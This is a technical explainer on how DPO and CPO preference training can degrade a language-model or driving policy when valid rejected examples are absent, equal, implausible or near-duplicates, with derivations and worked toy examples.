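# How DPO and CPO can damage a policy when valid negative examples are missing

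## Preference pairs, DPO and CPO, and what makes a negative valid

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) train a language model on pairs of responses to the same input, where a person or a scoring program preferred one response and rejected the other. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Developers first used DPO for dialogue and summaries and CPO for translation. They now also apply this kind of training to models that act over many steps, such as driving systems and research agents. Both methods depend on the rejected response being a real mistake, and training can make the model worse when it isn't.

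Suppose an engineer wants a language model to steer a car around a track in a simulator, and she has two hundred recorded laps by a skilled driver. She can use the driver's actions as the preferred side of each comparison, but no lap contains an error to use as the rejected side. Training needs a pair, so she has to find a rejected example elsewhere. She could use a different clean lap, a random swerve into the barrier, or the driver's own steering angle with a little noise added. The code will run on any of these, but each is a poor choice for a different reason.

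### From imitation to preference pairs

A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability in a given state. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the state, $y$ is a response and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model. The state is all the information the model has before it responds, such as a prompt, the conversation so far, or the car's position and speed. A language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole response is the product of each token's probability given the state and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, such as one lap. The formulas below apply whether a developer compares two actions at a single bend or two whole laps from the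 same starting line.

The simplest way to train a policy on good laps is to make it copy them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which people in robotics and control call behaviour cloning. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the driver did.

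When a driving policy learns only by imitating human drivers, its small errors can accumulate. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane reaches positions that the demonstrations rarely cover, and makes further errors there. The imitation loss can also penalise safe and dangerous errors equally. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. A plan that runs a few metres ahead of the human driver's may end in a collision, while a plan that stops a few metres short is usually safe, yet a squared-error loss gives both the same penalty. In the paper's tests on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark with scores out of 100, a policy trained only to imitate human driving scored 82.5. The same design scored 88.8 when its training target also included rule-based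 safety scores.

A preference pair supplies information that a demonstration lacks. It consists of a state $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). Researchers also call the preferred response the positive and the rejected one the negative.

### The DPO loss

DPO rests on a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that a judge prefers one response to another then depends only on the gap between their rewards:

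$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

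Before DPO, developers commonly fitted a separate reward model to a set of comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the origin of the method, found a way round the reward model. The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and drift has a known form:

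$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the model after SFT. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it: the smaller $\beta$ is, the further the best policy moves for a given reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, there to make the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

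$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big).$$

Now the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses belong to the same state, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains for each response is the change in its log-probability since the start of training. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal one, that change is

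$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the DPO loss compares the change for the preferred response with the change for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs. The margin, $h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$, measures how far training has moved the preferred response ahead of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the initial policy, so the margin starts at zero for every pair.

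DPO rewards improvement over the reference policy, which doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will favour the preferred response. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected response 10%, and training raises the preferred response to 2% but leaves the rejected one at 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.659, but the policy still produces the rejected response five times as often as the preferred one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse this situation in general and show that DPO can lower its loss while the policy continues to favour the rejected response.

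### The CPO loss

CPO comes from machine translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They objected that DPO's reference policy doubles both the memory requirement and the processing time, so they replaced it with a uniform policy, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms in DPO's formula then cancel.

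Xu and colleagues support the simplified loss with a theorem. If the reference policy were an ideal policy that exactly matched the distribution of preferred responses, the simplified loss would be an upper bound on the DPO loss (up to a constant), so reducing it would also lower the bound. However, developers normally use the SFT model as the reference policy, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem does not cover DPO in that form.

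Dropping the reference policy also removes what tied the new policy to the old one. Xu and colleagues therefore require the policy to stay close to the distribution of preferred responses, a requirement that reduces to an SFT term. The full CPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,]\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

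The expression before the minus sign in the middle compares the two responses. The expression after it is the log-likelihood term, which is the SFT loss on the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Unlike DPO, CPO has no reference policy and directly trains the policy to make the preferred response probable.

For the same pair, when the preferred response's probability rises from 1% to 2% and the rejected one's stays at 10%, CPO's comparison term falls from 0.815 to 0.777 and its log-likelihood term falls from 4.61 to 3.91. Both comparison values are above 0.693, the value for two equally probable responses, because CPO's margin is negative while the rejected response is more probable.

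Three different methods share the abbreviation CPO. The study of gridworld and racing policies, which provides the main evidence on missing negatives, uses the contrastive method of Xu and colleagues. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the abbreviation for a method of balancing several objectives, and the paper on DPO's conditional equivalence to RLHF uses it for Constrained Preference Optimization.

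In both losses, the rejected response appears only through its probability. No term measures how much worse it is than the preferred response, or whether it is worse at all. The labels $y_w$ and $y_l$ alone determine which response training favors, so if they are swapped, training runs just as smoothly but favors the worse response.

### Why developers accept the dependence on pairs

The appeal of DPO and CPO is mostly practical. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory at once for classic RLHF and two for DPO. CPO needs only the policy. The saving can be even larger for a policy that acts, because each new sample requires another simulator run or another round of web searches. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks,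 gives the cost of online interaction as the reason for choosing DPO.

The drawback is that the policy can learn only what a fixed set of pairs contains. In driving, preference pairs are both the supervision and the data, so Yang and colleagues' survey describes the construction of these pairs as "the central design choice".

Developers often use the worst of several samples as the rejected response. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing four responses per prompt from the developers' own SFT model and scoring them with another model. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For safety prompts, the developers also required a score gap of at least one point, and they discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The OffSeeker recipe is similar but compares whole trajectories. It pairs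 each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, and keeps a pair only if the preferred attempt has a strictly higher score. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

These recipes assume that some samples are failures and that a judge can recognise them. The engineer with two hundred clean laps has no failed samples and no such judge.

### A working definition of a valid negative

The gridworld and racing study is *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. Its abstract warns that DPO and CPO "risk policy degradation without valid negatives" and does not define the term. The definition that follows is therefore a working one, put together from the way the two losses operate and from what other researchers have found about preference data. A rejected response is a valid negative if it meets three conditions:

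1. It is really worse than the preferred response, judged by the purpose of the task and not by the label.
2. The current policy might produce it.
3. It differs from the preferred response in the decision, and not only in form.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why a valid negative must be worse than the preferred response. If two responses are equally good, the model predicts that judges will split evenly between them, so a single recorded preference is random and is not evidence of a reward gap.

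DPO's original recipe ensures that the policy might produce the rejected response, because Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference policy. When a dataset comes from another model that isn't available, they advise fitting the reference policy to the preferred responses before DPO begins, to reduce the mismatch. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that DPO converged slowly on a dataset originally collected for another series of models, and that a round of SFT on the preferred responses beforehand made the updates more stable. This evidence is less direct, because the experiment concerns the mismatch of the whole dataset and doesn't isolate the rejected responses. For the rejected side specifically, Xu and colleagues chose translations that were "good but not perfect", such as one that omits a detail, and found that artificially garbled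 ones worked less well.

The requirement that the decisions differ matters most for policies that act. Two descriptions of a manoeuvre can word the same turn of the wheel differently, and a policy that learns to favour one wording learns nothing about driving. Standard DPO also compares whole responses, so one mistake in a long chain of reasoning penalises the entire chain, as Xiao and colleagues note. Similarly, a rejected lap with one bad corner and eleven good ones meets all three conditions as a lap, but most of its actions are fine.

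A negative can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and DriveDPO gives some idea of how much that matters. Shang and colleagues drew 1,024 candidate trajectories from the current policy in each round and compared several ways of choosing the rejected one. Rejecting the candidate with the lowest combined score for safety and resemblance to human driving raised the benchmark result from 88.8 to 89.3. Rejecting an unsafe candidate close to the preferred trajectory gave 89.7, and rejecting an unsafe one close to the human driver's path gave 90.0. The paper calls the best-against-worst pairs "overly simplistic", but they still improved the result, so a crude negative can be useful if it is really worse than the preferred example. Better negatives added at most another 0.7 points here.

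There is also a serious case for caring less about negatives. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, held the preferred responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones, and saw little change in performance. Improving the preferred responses helped consistently. Their theory offers an explanation. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the preferred responses come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones, with the two drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

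$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Preference data affect the trained policy only through the ratio of how often a response is preferred to how often it is rejected. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only where preferred responses are rare can therefore lead to similar policies, even if one set is much worse than the other.

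This result limits what one can claim for negatives, but they are still necessary. By the same formula, when the two distributions coincide, the ratio is one everywhere and the best policy is the unchanged reference policy. Pan and colleagues say that DPO then lacks a learning signal. They find that *how bad* the rejected responses are often matters little, provided that there is a contrast to learn from, which the engineer may not have.

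### Four ways a valid negative can be missing

The conditions can fail separately, and the failures call for different remedies, so it helps to have names for them.

- **Absent negative:** no rejected response exists. Every recorded lap is clean, and the data contain nothing to put in the slot.
- **Equal negative:** the rejected response is as good as the preferred one. The preferred lap passes an obstacle on the left, the rejected lap passes it on the right, and both are safe and equally fast.
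- **Implausible negative:** the rejected response is so bad that the policy would never produce it. On an empty straight, the rejected action is a full turn into the barrier.
- **Near-duplicate negative:** the rejected response is almost identical to the preferred one. The preferred action steers 10.0 degrees to the left and the rejected action 10.1.

DPO and CPO both need a value for $y_l$, so when a negative is absent, someone fills the gap, usually with one of the other three kinds. Among the engineer's options at the start, a different clean lap is an equal negative, the random swerve is an implausible one, and the driver's own steering with a little noise is a near-duplicate. The dataset then has a complete set of pairs, so anyone who opens it later is unlikely to notice that a negative was absent.

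Equal and near-duplicate negatives are easy to confuse because both are about as good as the preferred response. An equal negative is far enough from the preferred response to be a different decision, such as passing on the left instead of the right, and a policy should keep both options. A near-duplicate differs so little, for example by a tenth of a degree of steering, that it normally doesn't count as a separate decision.

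However, two actions can be close without being near-duplicates. The best negatives in DriveDPO were trajectories that ran close to the human driver's path but were unsafe. If a tenth of a degree separates a clean pass from a scraped wall, the choice between the two actions matters, and the rejected one may be the most useful negative in the dataset.

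## What the loss does to a pair whose negative is not valid

Each training step moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is opposite to the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of the loss. We can see what an invalid negative does by differentiating the DPO and CPO losses, which gives the push on each response's probability.

### The two gradients

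Let $m = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the DPO margin. A single pair contributes $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ to the loss. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference policy is frozen, so it appears only in $m$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ it shrinks slowly, to 0.40 at a margin of 4 and 0.10 at a margin of about 22. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

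The weight depends on how far training has already moved the pair, not on how often the policy makes the mistake. Every pair starts at $m = 0$, so an action the policy takes once in a million attempts gets the same initial weight as one it takes half the time, even though the rare action needs almost no correction.

With CPO's margin, $m_C = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the same steps give

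$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_C)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] \;-\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

With CPO, a pair that the policy already ranks correctly starts with a smaller weight than with DPO. If the preferred action has probability 0.45 and the rejected one 0.000001, $m_C$ is about 13 and the starting weight is 0.21, compared with 0.5 for DPO (both with $\beta = 0.1$). CPO's pairwise term therefore handles implausible negatives slightly better than DPO's.

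The last part of the CPO gradient is plain imitation, and no shrinking weight applies to it. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) analyse DPO with an added imitation term, whose gradient has the same structure. They find that with $\beta = 0.1$ and an imitation coefficient of 1, imitation contributes at least ten times as much as the comparison to the push on the preferred response. The ratio is this large because $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_C)$ can never exceed 0.1. So at that setting, CPO is mostly imitation with a small amount of contrast.

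### The comparison fixes only a ratio

The DPO margin can be rearranged as

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The second logarithm is a constant, so the loss for a given pair depends on the trained policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two responses. A policy that gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.04 and 0.01. All other responses share the remaining probability, which is 0.5 under the first policy and 0.95 under the second. The loss does not determine which of these policies training will produce, or which other responses receive the remaining probability.

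*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination, and *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one equation with two unknowns. In the *C-3DPO* example, the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the preferred response is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet that condition, with both higher than under the reference policy, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005, with both lower. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, which gives a ratio of 5, but the slip does not affect the argument.) Both probabilities can rise only so far because they cannot sum to more than one, but both can approach zero while the loss stays at its minimum.

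The reference policy doesn't prevent this, even though DPO comes from an objective that penalises drift from it. Guo and colleagues show why by rewriting the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, as the sum of two terms. One term raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often judges prefer it. The other, a regulariser, holds the policy close to the reference and doesn't use the preference labels. The regulariser would determine the individual probabilities if developers could compute it over every possible response. In practice they compute it only on the pairs in the dataset, where it too depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise notes that DPO keeps this ratio near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own.

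CPO's pairwise term has the same limitation, but its imitation term partly makes up for it. The imitation term is 0.92 when the preferred response has probability 0.4 and 3.22 when it has probability 0.04, so CPO favours the first policy. The imitation term still doesn't determine how the policy divides the remaining probability among the other responses.

Suppose that a reference policy passes an obstacle on the left or on the right with probability 0.45 each and crashes 5% of the time, and that the pair in the dataset prefers left to right. A policy that goes left 4% of the time, goes right 1% of the time and crashes 90% of the time has raised the ratio of left to right from 1 to 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, its DPO loss is 0.626, lower than the initial 0.693. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the general point that a change lowers the DPO loss but makes the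 policy's outputs worse if it improves the ranking of two responses in the data while moving probability to worse responses outside the data. They add that collecting the pairs from the initial model does not rule this out, because the policy moves away from that model as it trains.

The loss permits such a policy, but training may not produce it. Whether it does depends on how changing one response's probability affects the others. The easiest case to start with is a policy where these effects are as weak as possible.

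### A fork with two good routes

Suppose the policy has four possible actions at the same obstacle. It goes left with probability 0.45, right with probability 0.45, crashes with probability 0.05 and stops with probability 0.05. Left and right are equally good.

A policy of this kind usually has a score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the logits are independent parameters, training can change one without changing the others. The total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the bracket in the DPO gradient is $+1$ for the preferred action's logit, $-1$ for the rejected action's, and 0 for the others. A margin gain of 4 therefore consists of a rise of 2 in the preferred action's logit and a fall of 2 in the rejected action's.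 *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives a matching result for the output layer of a language model that answers with a single token, where the updates for the preferred and rejected tokens are exact opposites.

The table gives the outcome for two invalid negatives, each after a margin gain of 4.

| Action | Before training | Left preferred to right | Left preferred to an action of probability 0.000001 |
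|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.450 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| Right | 0.450 | 0.017 | 0.116 |
| Crash | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Stop | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

When the negative (right) is as good as the preferred route (left), training multiplies the probability of left by $e^2$, or 7.39, and the probability of right by $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The probability of right falls from 0.450 to 0.017, so the policy is now nearly as likely to crash as to go right.

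With the implausible negative, right loses about three quarters of its probability even though it was never compared with anything. Left's share again grows 7.39 times before rescaling, but the rejected action has almost no probability to lose, so rescaling shrinks all the other actions' probabilities by the same factor. Right therefore remains nine times as likely as crashing.

A short formula covers both cases. If one small step raises the preferred logit by $c$ and lowers the rejected logit by $c$, the probability $\pi_k$ of any action $k$ outside the pair changes by about

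$$-\,c\,\pi_k\,(\pi_w - \pi_l),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions. Actions outside the pair lose probability whenever the preferred action is already the more probable of the two. With an implausible negative that is nearly always so, and the pair then works much like a demonstration of the preferred action. If the rejected action is the more probable one, the others gain, and the gainers include the crash.

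The DPO loss also has nothing that later raises the probability of the right response once it has fallen. Pan and colleagues observe that the objective contains no gradient that would make a good response more likely if it is missing from the comparisons.

At the fork itself, the policy improves. The chance of a good action, left or right, rises from 0.90 to about 0.97 in both cases, because crashing and stopping also become rarer. But the policy has lost an alternative, which it may need if traffic blocks the left-hand route after it has committed, or if it carries its habit over to a similar fork where only the right is open. An evaluation that counts successes on familiar forks would not detect this loss.

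A margin of 4 is also early in training. The weight there is 0.40, so the push is still 80% as strong as it was at the start. If training continues until the margin is 22, the probability of "right" is about 3 in 10 billion with the equal negative and 1 in 60,000 with the implausible one.

In a softmax policy with independent logits, DPO gives an implausible rejected action the same push as any other, although some analyses suggest that such negatives should do more damage. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the DPO gradient divides each response's term by that response's probability, and concludes that responses which are already unlikely receive larger updates. *3D-Properties* (2024) measures how steeply the loss changes with each of the two probabilities and finds that the rejected side is steeper by the ratio of preferred to rejected probability.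 For left against a one-in-a-million action, that ratio is 450,000. Both results are correct for gradients with respect to the probabilities, but training updates the parameters. Moving the logit of a very unlikely action changes its probability by a correspondingly tiny amount, which cancels the steeper slope. The loss is still asymmetric in the two probabilities. Cho and colleagues plot it for a reference policy with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and it is lowest where the rejected probability is close to zero, whatever the preferred probability is. DPO can therefore lower its loss without raising the probability of the preferred response.

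### What CPO's imitation term adds

CPO trains on the good action directly, but for a softmax policy, imitating left at the fork also lowers the logit of every other action. A step that raises $\log\pi_\theta(\text{left})$ raises left's logit in proportion to $1 - \pi_\theta(\text{left})$ and lowers each other logit in proportion to that action's probability. At the start of training, these changes are proportional to $+0.55$ for left, $-0.45$ for right, and $-0.05$ each for crashing and stopping. The logit of the most probable alternative falls most, and here that alternative is right, the other good route.

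With $\beta = 0.1$ and *right* as the rejected action, imitation pushes *right*'s logit down at a rate of 0.45 and the comparison adds only 0.05, so imitation accounts for nine tenths of the push. With the one-in-a-million negative, the comparison doesn't change *right*'s logit, but imitation still pushes it down at 0.45. Starting from the last column of the table, one imitation step of unit size lowers the probability of *right* from 0.116 to 0.093.

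This depends on which examples the imitation term is applied to. If the driver's data also contain right-hand passes as preferred examples, each one raises right's logit again, and with an even mixture the policy settles at half and half. But if someone builds pairs from clean laps, with left-hand passes preferred and right-hand passes rejected, the imitation term never raises right's logit and the comparison term only lowers it. Simple imitation on the same laps would have taught the policy both routes, but training on these pairs teaches it to drop the right-hand one.

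### When the two responses hardly differ

A different problem arises when the rejected response is almost the same as the preferred one. The two gradients in the bracket are then also almost the same, so they mostly cancel. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that answer questions about images, analyzes this gradient and concludes that a way of building pairs is effective only so far as it makes the difference between the two gradients large.

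In one such pair, the preferred action steers 10.0 degrees to the left and the rejected one steers 10.1. If the policy writes the angle as text, one character at a time, both responses open with "10.", and the probability of that opening cancels exactly. The policy can learn only that 0 is better than 1 as the next digit. If it had given each of those digits a probability of 0.3, a margin gain of 4 raises the probability of 0 to 0.83 and lowers that of 1 to 0.02, while the other eight digits together fall from 0.40 to 0.15. The policy becomes confident about the last digit, even though a tenth of a degree makes no difference to the car.

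A small gradient can still do harm. If the parameters can hardly separate the two responses, the margin hardly moves, so the weight stays near 0.5 and the pair keeps pushing the parameters slightly until training ends. The effect of one pair is negligible, but over thousands of pairs systematic differences between the responses add up, while random ones tend to average out. For example, if the engineer's software records the driver's angles to one decimal place and the program that adds noise writes four, the preferred response in every pair is the shorter number. The policy can then easily lower the loss on the whole dataset by learning a preference for short numbers that has nothing to do with driving.

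### The margin at which training would stop

The margin gain of 4 used so far was arbitrary. The loss implies a stopping point, which shows why an equal negative does more damage than its small weight in the dataset suggests.

Suppose that many judges compare the same two responses and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\beta m) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

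Its derivative is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, and so the best margin is

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Asadi and colleagues reach an equivalent expression by giving the preferred response a label slightly below 1. For two equally good responses, $p = 0.5$ and $m^* = 0$, so DPO keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. (CPO's pairwise term has the same optimum for its own margin, so it pulls the two towards equal probability.) For $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best margin is about 22, so the ratio between the two responses has to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or roughly 3.5 billion. With $\beta = 1$, the same preference requires a factor of only 9. At $p = 1$ there is no best margin, because the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows.

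On this account, equally good negatives would be harmless if the data showed the tie, because the best update would then be no update. But most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, which puts the observed preference rate at 1 for whichever response the judge chose. When two routes are equally good, that choice is random, yet it affects the loss in the same way as a unanimous preference.

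*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) considers two actions, one of which judges always prefer. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this certainty only with an infinite reward gap, which outweighs any finite penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The best policy therefore gives the losing action zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference policy restrains training less as preferences become more one-sided. Small samples make this worse because the observed preferences can be unanimous when the true ones are not. If 80% of judges prefer one response, three labels will all favour it about half the time.

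Azar and colleagues checked this on a policy with three actions and one parameter for each, much like the fork. The data had one label for each pair of actions, with the first action beating the other two and the second beating the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the first action at every regularisation strength they tried, and ten repetitions gave nearly identical curves. They also argue that the opposite case, an action that never wins, is more common in real data. When there are many possible actions and few comparisons, some actions will appear only once or twice and never win, and DPO drives their probability towards zero. This happens to Right if it appears in the dataset only once, in the rejected column.

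Why should classic RLHF suffer less, if it rests on the same Bradley-Terry model? Azar and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model helps by being imperfect. Developers regularise it, so its rewards stay finite even when every label agrees, and with finite rewards the penalty for drift keeps its force. DPO removes the reward model and loses that restraint. (Their own remedy, a loss called IPO, sets a finite target for the margin.)

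Two things weaken this conclusion in practice. First, developers stop training long before the margin becomes infinite, as Azar's group and Asadi's both acknowledge. The trained policy's margin on an equal pair is then finite, but its size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on the merits of the two routes. Second, labels can average out across similar pairs. Suppose the dataset contains a hundred similar forks, and the coin tosses favoured left at about half of them. If the policy treats these forks as one situation, the preference rate is near 0.5 and training changes the policy little. A policy that can tell the forks apart may memorise each toss instead. Averaging also fails if the labels lean one way for an irrelevant reason, for example because the recordings the engineer labelled as preferred came from a driver who habitually goes left.

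### Where this account runs out

In all these calculations the preferred action gained. With independent logits this is no accident. The small step that raises the preferred logit by $c$ and lowers the rejected one by $c$ changes the preferred probability by about

$$c\,\pi_w\,(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l),$$

which is positive for any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. CPO's imitation term only adds to the increase. An update on one pair can therefore never lower that pair's preferred response, whether the negative is equal, implausible or a near-duplicate. Invalid negatives can cost such a policy its other good options, but they can't make it worse at the response it is learning to prefer.

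Researchers have nevertheless reported likelihood displacement in language models trained with DPO, in which the preferred response becomes less probable while the loss improves. Training on a single pair cannot cause this when each response has its own independent logit, so the harm must have another cause.

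## Why the preferred response can lose probability too

At the fork, the policy had a separate logit for each action, so training could raise one without changing the others. But a neural network computes all its logits from the same parameters, so an update that makes one response less likely usually changes the probabilities of many others. It can make the preferred response less likely too.

### Three steering angles and one parameter

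Suppose a policy can steer 1, 2 or 4 degrees to the left. Its only parameter, $t$, sets the logits to $t$ for 1 degree, $2t$ for 2 degrees and $4t$ for 4 degrees, so increasing $t$ favours larger angles. The reference policy has $t = 0$, which gives each action probability one third. The dataset contains one pair, with 2 degrees preferred to 1 degree.

The DPO margin is $2t - t = t$. With $\beta = 1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(t)$, which keeps falling as $t$ grows.

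| | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees (preferred) | 0.333 | 0.114 |
| 1 degree (rejected) | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| 4 degrees (in no pair) | 0.333 | 0.844 |
| Margin | 0 | 1 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |

The loss has more than halved, but the preferred action's probability has also fallen by two thirds. The policy now steers 4 degrees most of the time, although no comparison in the data includes that action.

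In a softmax policy, an action's log-probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate across all actions. As $t$ grows from zero, that average rate is $(1 + 2 + 4)/3 \approx 2.33$, while the preferred action's logit rises at a rate of 2, so the preferred action loses probability from the first step.

This policy is an extreme case because no value of $t$ gives the preferred action a probability above 0.346. A large network is far less constrained, so the example shows only that the loss allows the preferred action's probability to fall like this.

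### The condition for a fall

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when one small DPO step lowers the preferred response. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities. Then

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big),$$

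where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is large when the same parameter changes would raise both responses. The preferred response falls when this overlap exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. The margin still grows, because the rejected response then falls further.

In the steering example, $g_w = 2 - 2.33 = -0.33$ and $g_l = 1 - 2.33 = -1.33$. The overlap, 0.44, exceeds the square of the preferred gradient, 0.11, so both actions lose probability. With independent logits, the difference in the first bracket is always positive, so the preferred action at the fork could only gain probability.

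Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement, and it can also make both responses more likely. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on a dataset of summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral and fall in Llama.

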